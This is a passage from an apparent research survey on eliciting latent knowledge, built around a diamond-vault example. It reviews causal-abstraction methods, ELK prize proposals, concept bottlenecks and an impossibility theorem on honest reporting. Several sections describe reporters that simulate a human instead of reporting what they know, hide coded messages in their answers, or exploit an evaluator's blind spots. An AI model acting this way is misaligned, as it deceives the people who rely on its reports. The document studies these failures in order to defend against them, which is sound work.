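|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00% | 20.60% |
| Readable digits | 0.00% | 20.50% |
| Extra examples | 90.90% | 92.00% |
| Interchange interventions | 93.93% | 94.85% |
| Interchange interventions and readable digits | 96.01% | 96.64% |

Training the network to make the digits readable had almost no effect on the role they played. A fact can therefore be readable without affecting what the network does, which is a problem for any method that judges a representation by how well a probe can read it. The same distinction appeared in BERT, a language model that Geiger and colleagues trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. With extra examples it labelled every pair correctly, yet its interchange intervention accuracy was very low. It evidently solved the task without using the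 chosen location in the way the human model required, though it might have kept the same variable elsewhere.

The good results in the table also depended on letting swaps move a digit from one position in the grid to another. When each digit could only replace a digit in the same position, interchange intervention accuracy was 99.47% in training and 16.88% on the test set. So a variable can play its role almost perfectly in the situations used for training and fail to play it in new ones. The same could happen with a vault whose training includes no hidden thefts. In a navigation task, the method improved results in all four kinds of new situation when combined with readable variables, but the best network still produced the right sequence of actions only 14.72% of the time for new directions.

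### Parts that nobody swaps

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (*INTERPBENCH*, 2024) found that this method can miss parts of the network that influence the output, because it swaps only the parts that correspond to a human variable. In their example, the human model computes 3x + 2 and the network has three nodes, only one of which is aligned with the human model. The aligned node passes every swap and the network always answers correctly, even though the other two nodes contribute to the output.

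A vault network could do the same by computing its answer as D + C₁ − C₂, where C₁ and C₂ are two copies of C in parts of the network that nobody swaps. The copies normally cancel, so the answer equals D, and copying D from another situation has exactly the right effect. But if the two copies differ, the answer changes even though the diamond has not moved.

To close the gap, Gupta and colleagues add a strictness loss. They copy each unaligned part from a source run into a base run, and penalise the network if the output differs from the correct output y_b for the base input:

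strictness loss = sum over pairs (b, s) of the discrepancy between y_b and N's output after swapping an unaligned part.

Gupta and colleagues compared the two methods on 16 small transformers whose algorithms they knew. Without the strictness loss, swapping parts that should have been irrelevant often changed the output. With it, swapping those parts had little effect, while swapping the aligned parts had a large one. Replacing an irrelevant part's activations with their average was also harmless, but setting them to zero could still change the output. They note that this may mean the networks do not fully implement the intended algorithms, although many researchers consider setting activations to zero an unreliable test. Each network carried out a single simple algorithm, so these results may not hold for a large predictor.

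The strictness loss would rule out the answer D + C₁ − C₂, but not the network that encodes (C, C), because only the first copy influences that network's answer.

### Any algorithm can match any network

So far, researchers have either fixed the alignment in advance or searched among perpendicular directions. The strongest objection to causal role as a criterion is that it becomes empty without some such restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow any alignment map that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates and back without loss. They prove that every algorithm for a task then abstracts every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

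1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Every layer retains enough information to identify the input exactly.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in an order that fits its layers.
5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly weak. The second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random parameters if we ignore rounding, and the third seems to hold for language models in practice, though it can fail in theory. The theorem covers only states that swaps between real inputs can produce, which are the ones researchers normally test.

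Roughly, the theorem holds because the map can do all of the algorithm's computation. A layer's activations identify the input, so the map can convert them into the values the algorithm's variables would have on that input. After a swap, it can convert the new values back into activations that lead the network to the output the algorithm requires. The network then only stores the input and produces an output. Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as a form of extreme overfitting.

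The fifth assumption protects the vault's owner only if the task includes hidden thefts, which a network that answers from C gets wrong. If the task includes only situations people can check, that network solves it. Provided the other assumptions hold, some map will then make the network look as if it answers from D.

Unlike the theorem, the experiments included networks that could not do the task. A network received four short lists of numbers and had to decide whether the first two matched each other if and only if the last two did. The intermediate results seemed to fade by the third layer with linear maps, but appeared intact in every layer with non-linear maps. Non-linear maps also reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on an untrained network with random parameters.

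Sutter and colleagues also tested a more realistic task, in which a language model has to supply the recipient's name in a sentence about one person giving something to another. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps aligned an algorithm for the task almost perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The maps could also align it with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

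### Restricting the map

A natural response is to allow only linear maps. The largest Pythia model began to learn the naming task after about 3,000 training steps, and the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance. An eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout training, so its accuracy could not be used to tell when the model had learned the task. But networks appear to encode some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map would miss those. Sutter and colleagues find the linear view appealing but say that they cannot justify it formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

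Another possibility is to prefer simple maps. The largest model needed a complex map at first, but later in training a map with one or two layers was enough. The complexity of the simplest map that works may indicate how much of the algorithm the network carries out itself. There is no established rule for how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies, and probing researchers argued over the same question for years without settling it. Still, map complexity could be another measure of difficulty in the test proposed earlier, which compares how much human-alignment training helps with D and with C.

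Researchers can also test the map on new cases. The map for the naming task worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names that had not appeared in training, so a held-out test is demanding only if its cases differ from the training cases in the right way. For the vault, the right test cases would be known kinds of deception that were not used to fit the map. Failure would show that the map is bad, but success would not guarantee that it works for a kind of deception nobody has discovered.

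The theorem applies mainly to analyses of networks that are already trained. Interchange intervention training avoids much of the problem because engineers choose the alignment first and then train the network to match it. The network can still encode the wrong variable in the chosen location, as the encoding (C, C) shows, but engineers can't improve a poor result by choosing a different map afterwards.

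In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying it. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if the same networks can implement both. To compare two networks, they make variants of each by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then measure how well a linear map can reconstruct one network's representations from another's. If each network's variants are no closer to it by this measure than the other network is, the score is close to 1. If the variants are always closer, the score is 0.

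They tested this on six hand-written transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six sort the list and two count duplicates. Using Gupta and colleagues' technique, they trained 100 variants of each transformer. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the naming task, they compared models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Scores averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between the families. This agrees with earlier work that traced different circuits in the two families.

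These results partly restore the link between representations and computation, since comparing many implementations can reveal a difference that a single pair of geometries might hide. Sun and Toneva also prove that the distance between two algorithms is bounded by the distance between the networks' representations plus several other terms, one of which measures how much implementations of the same algorithm can differ. If any alignment map is allowed, that term is as large as it can be and we can infer very little from the bound, which is the same problem Sutter and colleagues raise.

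Nobody can make variants of a person, but designers could build a network that implements the human causal model of the vault and compare its variants with the predictor. They would still have to choose the test situations. Two networks that behave differently only when a theft is hidden would look equivalent if the test included no hidden thefts.

### Why truth is cheap

Logic has a simpler version of the same problem that doesn't involve interventions. To interpret a set of sentences, a logician assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each predicate, and this assignment determines whether the sentences are true. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic is true under some interpretation. So anyone free to choose what the words refer to can make almost any consistent story true.

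A reporter has a similar freedom. The labels are sentences such as "the diamond is present", and the predictor's activations are the objects that the words might refer to. Training rewards any interpretation that makes the labels true, so "diamond" could come to refer to the activations that indicate what the owner will believe. Such a reporter translates consistently and never misstates what it has read, but it gives the words the wrong meanings. A larger predictor makes this worse because it has more activations that the words could refer to.

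Interventions narrow the choice because the words must fit both the labels and the way the predictor computes. But two things can have the same causal role. Without its labels, a model of the solar system might pass for a simple model of an atom. If the vault also contained a ruby that the same camera could see and the same thieves could steal, the ruby and the diamond would follow identical causal rules. To tell their variables apart, people would have to look at what sets them, for example by removing the ruby and seeing which variable changes. This works only when people know what has happened, as they would with a visible ruby.

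### Interventions chosen through the reporter

Abram Demski's entry for the ELK prize uses the reporter to define interventions on the predictor. In the Alignment Research Center's account, a person first asks the reporter questions about a situation, then picks a question and a different answer, such as "gone" when the reporter answered "present". A search finds the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter give the new answer. The predictor then recomputes everything that depends on the change, the reporter answers further questions, and the person judges whether those answers are plausible.

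This could catch a human simulator because the person knows something that the picture does not show. Suppose the person starts with a safe diamond, specifies a theft that leaves the picture unchanged, and asks whether a jeweller who opened the vault would find the diamond. A direct translator reads the altered state and answers no. A simulator that looks only at the picture answers yes, which the person knows is wrong. The case can be as complicated as the person likes, because they specified what happened and don't have to work it out.

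The Alignment Research Center gives two counterexamples. First, the reporter may need to consult widely scattered parts of the predictor, and different parts on different occasions, so no small and natural change corresponds to removing the diamond. Second, a bad reporter could monitor one fixed part of the predictor and act as a human simulator as long as that part looked normal. If somebody had altered that part, the reporter would treat the alteration as a coded message, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and answer as a person would under that supposition. Writing the message takes a much smaller change than constructing a realistic theft, so the search for the smallest change would select the message, and the later answers would all be consistent.

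Adding random noise to the predictor's state might erase the coded message that only the reporter can read, but the reporter could store the message in many places at once, and the noise might also disrupt an honest translator. A better check would use the predictor's own forecast. If the person supposes that a thief takes the diamond in front of a working camera, the predicted picture should change to show an empty pedestal, whereas a coded message would leave it unchanged. But a successful hidden theft also leaves the picture unchanged, so this check doesn't help in the case that matters most.

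Demski's proposal lets the reporter determine which change counts as removing the diamond. The same freedom makes unrestricted alignment maps useless, and the coded message exploits it. Engineers can remove that freedom by fixing the location of D in advance, but they then need a predictor that keeps D there.

### Comparing the two criteria

The two criteria are independent, and the vault provides an example of each combination. Suppose the human geometry comes from people who see only the camera's picture. The similarities in the encoding (0.1D, C) have a correlation above 0.9999 with the human ones, and those in (D, 0.1C) have a correlation of about −0.19, but either encoding can support either answer.

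| | Causal role of the diamond matched | Causal role of the diamond not matched |
|---|---|---|
| **Human geometry matched** | Encodes (0.1D, C) and answers from D | Encodes (0.1D, C) and answers from C |
| **Human geometry not matched** | Encodes (D, 0.1C) and answers from D | Encodes (D, 0.1C) and answers from C |

Only the two networks in the left column answer correctly about a hidden theft, so the owner should care more about causal role than about geometry. The top right cell has a real example in the language models that represented numbers as if they had a category boundary at 10 but could not sort numbers by their digits when asked.

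Similarity is much easier to measure than causal role. The participants in THINGS only had to pick the odd one out, and didn't need a theory of how they did it. To test causal role, researchers have to name the variables and state the rules that connect them. For interchange intervention training, they also have to assign each variable a place in the network. Geiger and colleagues already knew a correct algorithm for each task in their experiments.

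Even the vault example needs a more careful causal model than the one above. In an early layer, the predictor may not yet have computed what the camera will show, so the human model must include the camera's condition. A working camera shows whatever is on the pedestal, a tampered one replays old footage of the diamond, and a broken one shows nothing. Removing the diamond should therefore change the picture only if the camera works. A designer who left this out would penalise a network for correctly predicting that the picture from a tampered or broken camera stays the same.

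If engineers had located the camera's condition in the predictor, they could also test a suspicious plan by copying in the value for a working camera and looking at the new forecast. If the forecast showed an empty pedestal, it would reveal a hidden theft without any reporter. However, when the predictor forecasts that the camera will show only old footage, it may never compute whether the diamond is still there, and the new forecast would then be unreliable.

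A predictor may also compute events in a different order from the one in which they happen. A theft causes an alarm to ring, but a predictor might infer the theft from the alarm. Changing its activation for the theft would then leave the alarm unchanged, although under the human model the alarm should stop. The predictor could have exactly the human concept of theft and still fail the test because it infers causes from effects. The human model may also be wrong, and a capable predictor could represent an event's causes more accurately than the people who wrote the rules.

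A causal model can be partial. Geiger and colleagues specified a single intermediate variable for BERT and left the rest of the network unconstrained. An owner could write causal rules for the few concepts that matter most, such as the diamond and the camera's condition, and rely on similarity judgments for the thousands of others that nobody has time to model.

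## Can a model that knows more than people be made to think in human concepts?

Human-alignment training arranges a predictor's representations like ours, but the predictor can still reason in other terms. A more ambitious approach makes human concepts part of how the predictor reaches its forecasts, so a bad translation makes the forecasts worse. This has a large practical advantage because people can label only the situations they understand, while the camera's later images show whether any forecast was right.

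### Thinking via a human imitator

Alex Turner worked out a version of this idea in *ELK Proposal*. Turner assumes, as Christiano and colleagues do, that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. He also assumes that engineers have a perfect simulation of the net belonging to the person who labels the training data. Training never changes this human net. It adjusts the predictor, an encoder that translates the predictor's state into values for the human net's nodes, and a decoder that translates the human net's conclusions back. A forecast then takes three steps:

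1. The predictor receives the actions and the first part of the video, and reasons about them for a while.
2. The encoder sets the nodes of the human net, which runs its own inference from there.
3. The decoder passes the result to the predictor, which reasons for the remaining time and outputs the second part of the video.

If the process has n steps and the human net runs for a fraction p of them, the predictor runs for n(1 − p)/2 steps, then the human net for pn, then the predictor for another n(1 − p)/2. With n = 300 and p = 1/3, each stage gets 100 steps. To answer a question, the encoder translates the predictor's final state into the human net, and a small reporter looks up the answer there.

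Honest encoding should make the forecasts more accurate because the human net draws good conclusions from accurate information. If the encoder sets the nodes to show that a thief has put a screen in front of the camera, the human net can work out what the camera will show next, so the predictor doesn't have to. An encoder that acts as a human simulator works out what a person would believe on seeing the video and sets the nodes to match. The human net's 100 steps are then wasted, because they only return beliefs that the encoder has already computed. Such an encoder fits every label but makes the forecasts less accurate.

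An encoder could still translate honestly during a forecast but simulate a person when a question is asked. To prevent this, Turner randomizes the hand-off time and the share p during training, including values of p at or near 0 and 1. Turner also lets the human net run for a while before the reporter reads it. The encoder then has no indication whether its output will be used for a forecast or an answer. One commenter worried that the predictor might reason in human concepts only until the hand-off and then switch to its own, and suggested handing over repeatedly at random intervals. Turner had proposed a similar change. After training, developers can set p to 0, so that the predictor does all the forecasting and uses the encoder only for questions.

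The reporter in this design reads a human net of fixed size, so the reporter does not become more complex as the predictor grows. The encoder does, so the counterexample of the very large predictor applies to the encoder instead. Leo Gao pointed out that the encoder might then simulate a person to fill in the answers people will check, and use the rest of the human net as scratch space for its own calculations.

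### Imaginary cameras

Evan Hubinger found a counterexample that Turner accepts as definite. The encoder uses everything the predictor has inferred to compute what extra cameras around the vault would show, then gives these views to the human net. The views are accurate, since real cameras in those places would have recorded the same images. In training, they give the human net a correct picture of events, so it helps with the forecast and also answers the questions correctly. But if a thief leaves a good enough replica, it would look like the diamond in these views too. The human net then concludes that the diamond is safe, although the predictor has inferred that it is gone.

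In the two-variable vault, D is whether the diamond is present and C is what the camera shows. Hubinger's encoder still reports C, but as it would be for a person with many more cameras. These cameras are imaginary, so there could be thousands of them. This improves on the original human simulator because it exposes every theft that would be visible from some angle, but it still misses thefts that no view would reveal.

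Other bad encoders don't pass on accurate views. The Alignment Research Center received similar proposals and noted that an encoder could describe to the human net an invented world where a computer in the corner of the room is running a calculation, and what happens next depends on its output. The human net then does the calculation, which may be exactly what the predictor needs, but its beliefs have almost nothing to do with the vault. A commenter on Turner's post raised the same worry, that training would use the human net as a "reservoir" of computation in unintended ways. Turner agreed that the current design would probably lead to this.

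Judging by the worst-case standard, he estimated a 90% chance that every simple design has a counterexample. The design still forces the plain human simulator to make worse forecasts in order to give its answers, which penalties on the reporter alone do not do. The argument is entirely theoretical, so how much this helps in practice is unknown.

### Forecasting only from answers

Turner's predictor can ignore the human net if the net isn't useful for prediction. Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar prevented this in another entry to the ELK contest, which won a prize. Their reporter takes in the observations and must answer questions about them in ordinary language. A separate component then forecasts the rest of the video using only those answers. If an accurate forecast depends on something that people would miss, a human simulator's answers leave it out, so the forecast is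 worse than one based on a direct translator's answers.

This design's weakness is that answers can carry hidden messages. A reporter could encode information in its choice of words, or in arbitrary answers to questions that people are unsure about. Penalties on the length and randomness of answers should remove the simplest codes. But the Alignment Research Center argues that the reporter always keeps some freedom, because people's observations never settle every fact. It could encode information in claims about the dark side of the moon, for example, or in answers to relevant questions if engineers banned irrelevant ones. People can't tell from the images whether somebody has tampered with a camera that looks normal, so the reporter could answer "yes" to mean that the next frame will be bright and "no" to mean that it will be dark. This would improve forecasts of the next frame but make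 the answers about tampering worthless.

### Compressing the predictor's state

A human simulator needs information about what the camera shows. Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and an entrant who signed as "P" won prizes for proposals to withhold that information. They would train another model to compress the predictor's state into a smaller state, Z. The reporter would have to answer a large set of questions from Z alone. Training would either make Z as small as possible or penalise Z whenever a further model could reconstruct the camera's images from it. The reporter should still be able to answer honestly, but it would no longer have the information to work out what a person would have seen.

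In the two-variable vault, the result depends on which questions are asked. Suppose all four combinations of D and C are equally likely, and the only question is whether the diamond is present. Z can then be a single bit, either D or C. If it is C, anybody can reconstruct the picture from it, so the penalty on reconstruction correctly favours D. Now add the question "What does the camera show?" To answer both questions honestly, Z needs both D and C, which takes two bits. A human simulator can answer both from C alone, with one bit. Since Z must now reveal the picture in either case, the reconstruction penalty no longer helps, and the pressure to keep Z small favours the human simulator.

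The Alignment Research Center's counterexample works in a similar way. The compressor first predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video, then stores the answers to the permitted questions in the shortest code that fits those beliefs. This code can be shorter than any honest one because it leaves out everything only the predictor understands. But finding the best code may require checking every world a person would consider possible, and it is unclear whether any compressor could do that with a realistic amount of computation. The Center accepts that the method makes it harder for a bad reporter to succeed. It expects the best practical compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

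### Concept bottlenecks

Researchers have built and measured a simpler system with the same aim. A concept bottleneck model first predicts the values of a fixed list of human concepts and then computes its final answer from those values. A model that identifies birds, for instance, might first score a photograph for black wings and medium size, and then predict the species from the scores. Its training usually minimises

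loss = task loss + λ × concept loss,

where the concept loss measures how far the scores lie from labels that people have supplied. Users can read the scores, and they can also correct one and see how the answer changes.

The scores often also carry information unrelated to their concepts, a problem known as leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" because the team helps it predict that the person is male. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatments from local biopsies. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the model's concepts, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its score for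 the tumour's grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then also changes the information about spread.

The vault shows why this matters for eliciting knowledge. Suppose a model has the single concept C and must predict the reading of a weight sensor under the pedestal, which depends on D. Training could lead to these scores:

| Situation | True value of C | Score for C |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, in view | 1 | 0.98 |
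| Gone, camera fooled | 1 | 0.80 |
| Safe, camera failed | 0 | 0.20 |
| Gone, in plain sight | 0 | 0.02 |

The exact score reveals D as well as C, and the rest of the model can use that score to predict the sensor. The concept still appears perfect, because rounding each score to 0 or 1 gives the right value of C every time. The information the owner wants about the theft is in the difference between 0.98 and 0.80, which looks like a slight change in confidence.

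Parisini and colleagues measure this kind of leakage by comparing each score with the true value of its concept. Let I(a, b) be the mutual information of a and b, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and let H(y) be the total uncertainty about the answer y. If c is a concept's true value and ĉ is the model's score, the concepts-task leakage is

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y)).

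In the example, if the four situations are equally likely, we can learn nothing about D from the true value of C but can work it out exactly from the score, so the leakage is 1, the highest possible value. A companion measure applies the same idea to pairs of concepts. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes another measure from information theory, tested mainly on synthetic data.

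Accuracy is a poor guide to leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple shapes, and both scored 100% on the concepts and on the task. They then replaced the models' concept scores with the true concept values. One model did as well as a final stage trained on true values, but the other fell 67.4 percentage points short because it had been relying on other information in its scores. Across eight datasets, the correlation between such shortfalls and CTL ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

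A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an energy-based model had a leakage score (CTL) of 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck. It scored low because it bypassed the concepts and predicted its answers from the image.

### Sealing the leak

The most direct solution is to convert every score to 0 or 1 and train the final stage separately on true concept values. This guarantees that nothing leaks, but it also discards everything useful that the concepts leave out. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) introduces a method with adjustable strength. Ordinary training requires each score to contain its concept but doesn't stop it from containing other information. The method adds a penalty on the squared distance between the score and a fixed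 target, which for a yes-or-no concept is 3 when the concept is true and −3 when it is false. It also adds noise to the scores, which makes small differences hard to use. In the vault example, this would pull 0.98 and 0.80 toward the same value, because C is 1 in both situations.

To measure what remained, the researchers left some known factors out of the concept list. They then calculated how much of the uncertainty about these factors the scores removed beyond what the true concept values could. The table compares ordinary concept bottlenecks with the strongest version of their method.

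| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strongest penalty | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (object shapes) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (object shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (bird species) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

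The method eliminated leakage in the two synthetic datasets, but accuracy collapsed because the listed concepts carried little information about the answer. It had a smaller effect on ordinary photographs, and almost none on CIFAR-10. A weaker penalty sometimes reduced leakage with almost no loss of accuracy. On Shapes3D, it cut leakage to 2.5% and left accuracy at 100%, but a somewhat stronger penalty cut leakage to 0.2% and accuracy to 32.2%. Leakage can therefore carry most of the information a model needs even when the measured amount is very low.

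Almudévar and colleagues also looked at factors irrelevant to the task. Ordinary concept bottlenecks kept some information about these factors, but every version of the new method removed all of it. This matches the earlier calculation, in which even a small penalty removed D if the forecasts didn't depend on it. If a theft doesn't change anything the sensors will record, a sealed bottleneck will probably discard information about the theft without any drop in accuracy that could alert the engineers.

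A longer list of concepts would reduce the loss of accuracy, but it also makes leakage easier. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) considers images that a linear classifier can sort from their d-dimensional representations. If the "concepts" are meaningless random directions, a number of them proportional to d is enough for a linear classifier to still sort the images, with high probability. People have words for many thousands of concepts, so a bottleneck that gave each one a continuous score might hardly restrict a predictor. *Concept Flow Models* recommends arranging the decision as a tree in which each branching point uses only its own concepts. With m branching points, preserving the classification takes about m times as many random concepts.

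### Letting some information through

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should stop trying to remove all leakage, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and users will not accept a model that is much less accurate than an ordinary one. It calls leakage benign if the representation splits into a part for each concept and a remainder. The remainder must hold all the useful information that the concepts miss, and the information the model needs about a concept must be in that concept's own part. Users can then change a concept without disturbing anything else.

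To encourage this, he adds a term to the loss that measures how well the model does its task after somebody sets all its concepts to their true values. Like the interchange intervention training described earlier, this trains the network to respond correctly when somebody changes a concept. In one experiment, a bird classifier had 22 named concepts and 500 other activations with no assigned meaning. It identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model that used only the 22 concepts and had no leakage. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well and used them in similar ways. For a typical species, they shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, even though the larger model had 522 inputs. Without the additional term, they shared 2.0.

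This is good evidence that a model can use human concepts properly while also relying on other information, but it doesn't help anyone read that information. A vault predictor of this kind might handle "burglar", "camera" and "pedestal" exactly as people do, but encode the hidden theft in its 500 unnamed activations. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if its concepts are incomplete. That is true, but it is more reassuring for an ornithologist, who can check the prediction by looking at the bird, than for a vault owner, who can't check for a hidden theft.

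### Chess concepts that people lack

Chess offers a way to study knowledge that has no human counterpart. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, started with only the rules and became stronger than any person by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its network. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it cannot have learned these concepts from human data. This makes the result useful evidence in the dispute over why models and people share concepts, although chess is much simpler and more sharply defined than the real world.

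The overlap with human concepts may shrink in a model's deeper layers, where its strongest play comes from. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be read with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may have lost these concepts or may hold them in a form that is harder to read.

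In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people do not. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations. AlphaZero examines many possible continuations from each position it considers. The researchers compared its activations along the continuation it preferred with those along worse ones, and searched for a direction that scored the preferred one higher while using as few activations as possible. Unlike most of the methods discussed so far, this step needs no human labels.

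The researchers then used two tests to narrow down the candidates. They trained a weaker network on example positions and kept a concept only if the network learned to choose AlphaZero's moves in new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed 27.1% for lack of novelty, keeping a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than patterns from human games did.

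Four top grandmasters then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. They first solved positions without help, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones. Each had won a world championship title in some form of the game, so they were unlikely to be just learning standard chess.

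The study had only four participants, so it is hard to tell whether they learned a concept or just got used to AlphaZero's style. The grandmasters found the right moves, but they may not have shared the concept behind them. Still, the study shows that people can learn at least some of what a superhuman system knows. The participants could trust what they learned because AlphaZero's results show that its moves are good. Nobody has a comparable record for checking a model's answers about a hidden theft.

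### New words for people and machines

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and models should develop new words for the concepts they don't yet share. Without a word for a concept, people have to describe it at length each time and can't easily combine it with other concepts. A new word also guards against wishful thinking. For example, researchers gave the name "sentiment neuron" to an activation that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A made-up name would have reminded them that the model's concept probably differs from the human one.

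They reject the view that larger models will end up with human concepts anyway. The gap between model and human concepts may have narrowed as models approached human ability, but they expect it to widen as models surpass us. They also admit that people can name a concept without understanding it. People can learn only what is slightly beyond their current knowledge, which is why Schut and colleagues recruited some of the world's best chess players.

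Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a method for creating such words. They add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. Each training example uses the word to request an answer, then gives an answer with the intended quality, such as flattery or brevity. For seven simple qualities, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples.

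The researchers then asked the model what each word meant. They checked each description by putting it in place of the word and measuring whether the model's answers changed in the same way. Longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, but some were much worse than the words they described. For example, one word that made the model use "like" very often worked fully, but its description closed only 32% of the gap.

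When asked for synonyms of a word that stood for single-sentence answers, the model Gemma suggested "lack", which no person would offer. Yet asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median response of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. So a description can pass a test of its effects on a model and still mislead the people who read it.

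### Discard it, leave it unread or name it

One of three things a designer can do with knowledge that doesn't fit human concepts is discard it, which has a real safety benefit. If a predictor cannot represent an obscure effect in transistors, it will not forecast that exploiting the effect makes the camera show a diamond. A search for plans that look good would then not favor those that depend on the effect, although it might still find one by chance. But the predictor also won't forecast a burglary that uses the effect, and its forecasts will be worse in general, so developers who want the most accurate system will be tempted to keep the knowledge. Discarding it also gives up on eliciting it, since a reporter cannot recover facts that the predictor no longer represents.

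Leaving the knowledge unread preserves accuracy, and the bird classifier shows that this need not damage the concepts people share with the model. The owner could also measure how much a forecast depends on the unread part by replacing that part with its values from an ordinary day. If the diamond then disappears from the predicted picture, the plan relies on something nobody can name and is suspect. Many harmless plans would also fail this test, because a predictor with knowledge that people lack will use it all the time.

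Extending the human vocabulary is the only option that could let the owner know what is going on, but it is slow. Learning a few concepts about a board game took some of the strongest players in the world, after tests had removed nearly all the candidate concepts. This option also depends on examples whose meaning people can work out. If engineers found a direction that separates two vaults with identical pictures, they could name it, but they would have to open some vaults to learn that it means "stolen".

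The most reasonable policy is probably to leave most of the model's knowledge unread and focus on naming the parts that determine whether a dangerous plan looks good. Discarding knowledge makes sense when an owner can accept worse forecasts, such as in a system that only has to guard against ordinary burglars.

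## Does the readout stay true where people would be fooled?

Whichever training a designer chooses, the vault's owner relies on a readout, a probe or reporter that has learned from cases people understand. The readout needs to keep reporting what the predictor has inferred even when people would be wrong. In the two-variable vault, the way to test this is to train the readout on cases where D, the diamond's presence, agrees with C, the camera's picture, and then test it on cases where they differ. A recent theorem limits what feedback from people can guarantee in such a test, and several experiments on language models come close to this setup.

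### Perfect feedback can still fail

Friedl and colleagues describe training with a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with two extra kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for an agent's choices, and utility nodes stand for what training rewards. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent observes before choosing. All other variables are latent for that agent, meaning it can only infer their values. In their main example, an AI system receives a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. The report doesn't include sunshine, so sunshine is latent for both the system and its developers.

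ELK is mainly concerned with variables that are latent for the people asking the questions. The system may have data that they lack, or it may interpret shared data better than they can. For example, a drone might stream laser measurements to an operator who cannot see any shapes in them. In either case, the developers can reward an answer only according to an evaluator's best guess.

An answer is truthful if it matches reality. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent itself considers most likely:

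honest answer = the y that maximises P_A(Y = y | what the agent observes),

where P_A is the probability in the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the two coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the question. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a good way to train honesty.

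The readout fails if the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can predict, because every agent that earns the highest reward then repeats them. A replica that fools the evaluator every time causes this kind of mistake. Random mistakes don't necessarily make the readout fail, because if the evaluator mislabels one scene in twenty by chance, the true label is still the most likely one for every scene.

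The impossibility theorem assumes an evaluator who makes no mistakes at all during training but would make some elsewhere. The proof has five steps:

1. Let U reward the agent for giving the most likely true answer, and let U′ reward it for matching the evaluator.
2. The evaluator is right in every training situation, so the same behaviour is optimal under both.
3. Consider an agent that pursues U′ everywhere and does so perfectly. By step 2, it also behaves perfectly under U during training.
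4. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that behave perfectly in training, it may produce this one.
5. In some situation outside training, the evaluator is wrong. The agent gives the evaluator's answer there, although its own model points to the truth.

In the vault example, U rewards reporting D and U′ rewards reporting C. The theorem generalizes the observation that both rules fit every label people can supply.

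### What the theorem leaves open

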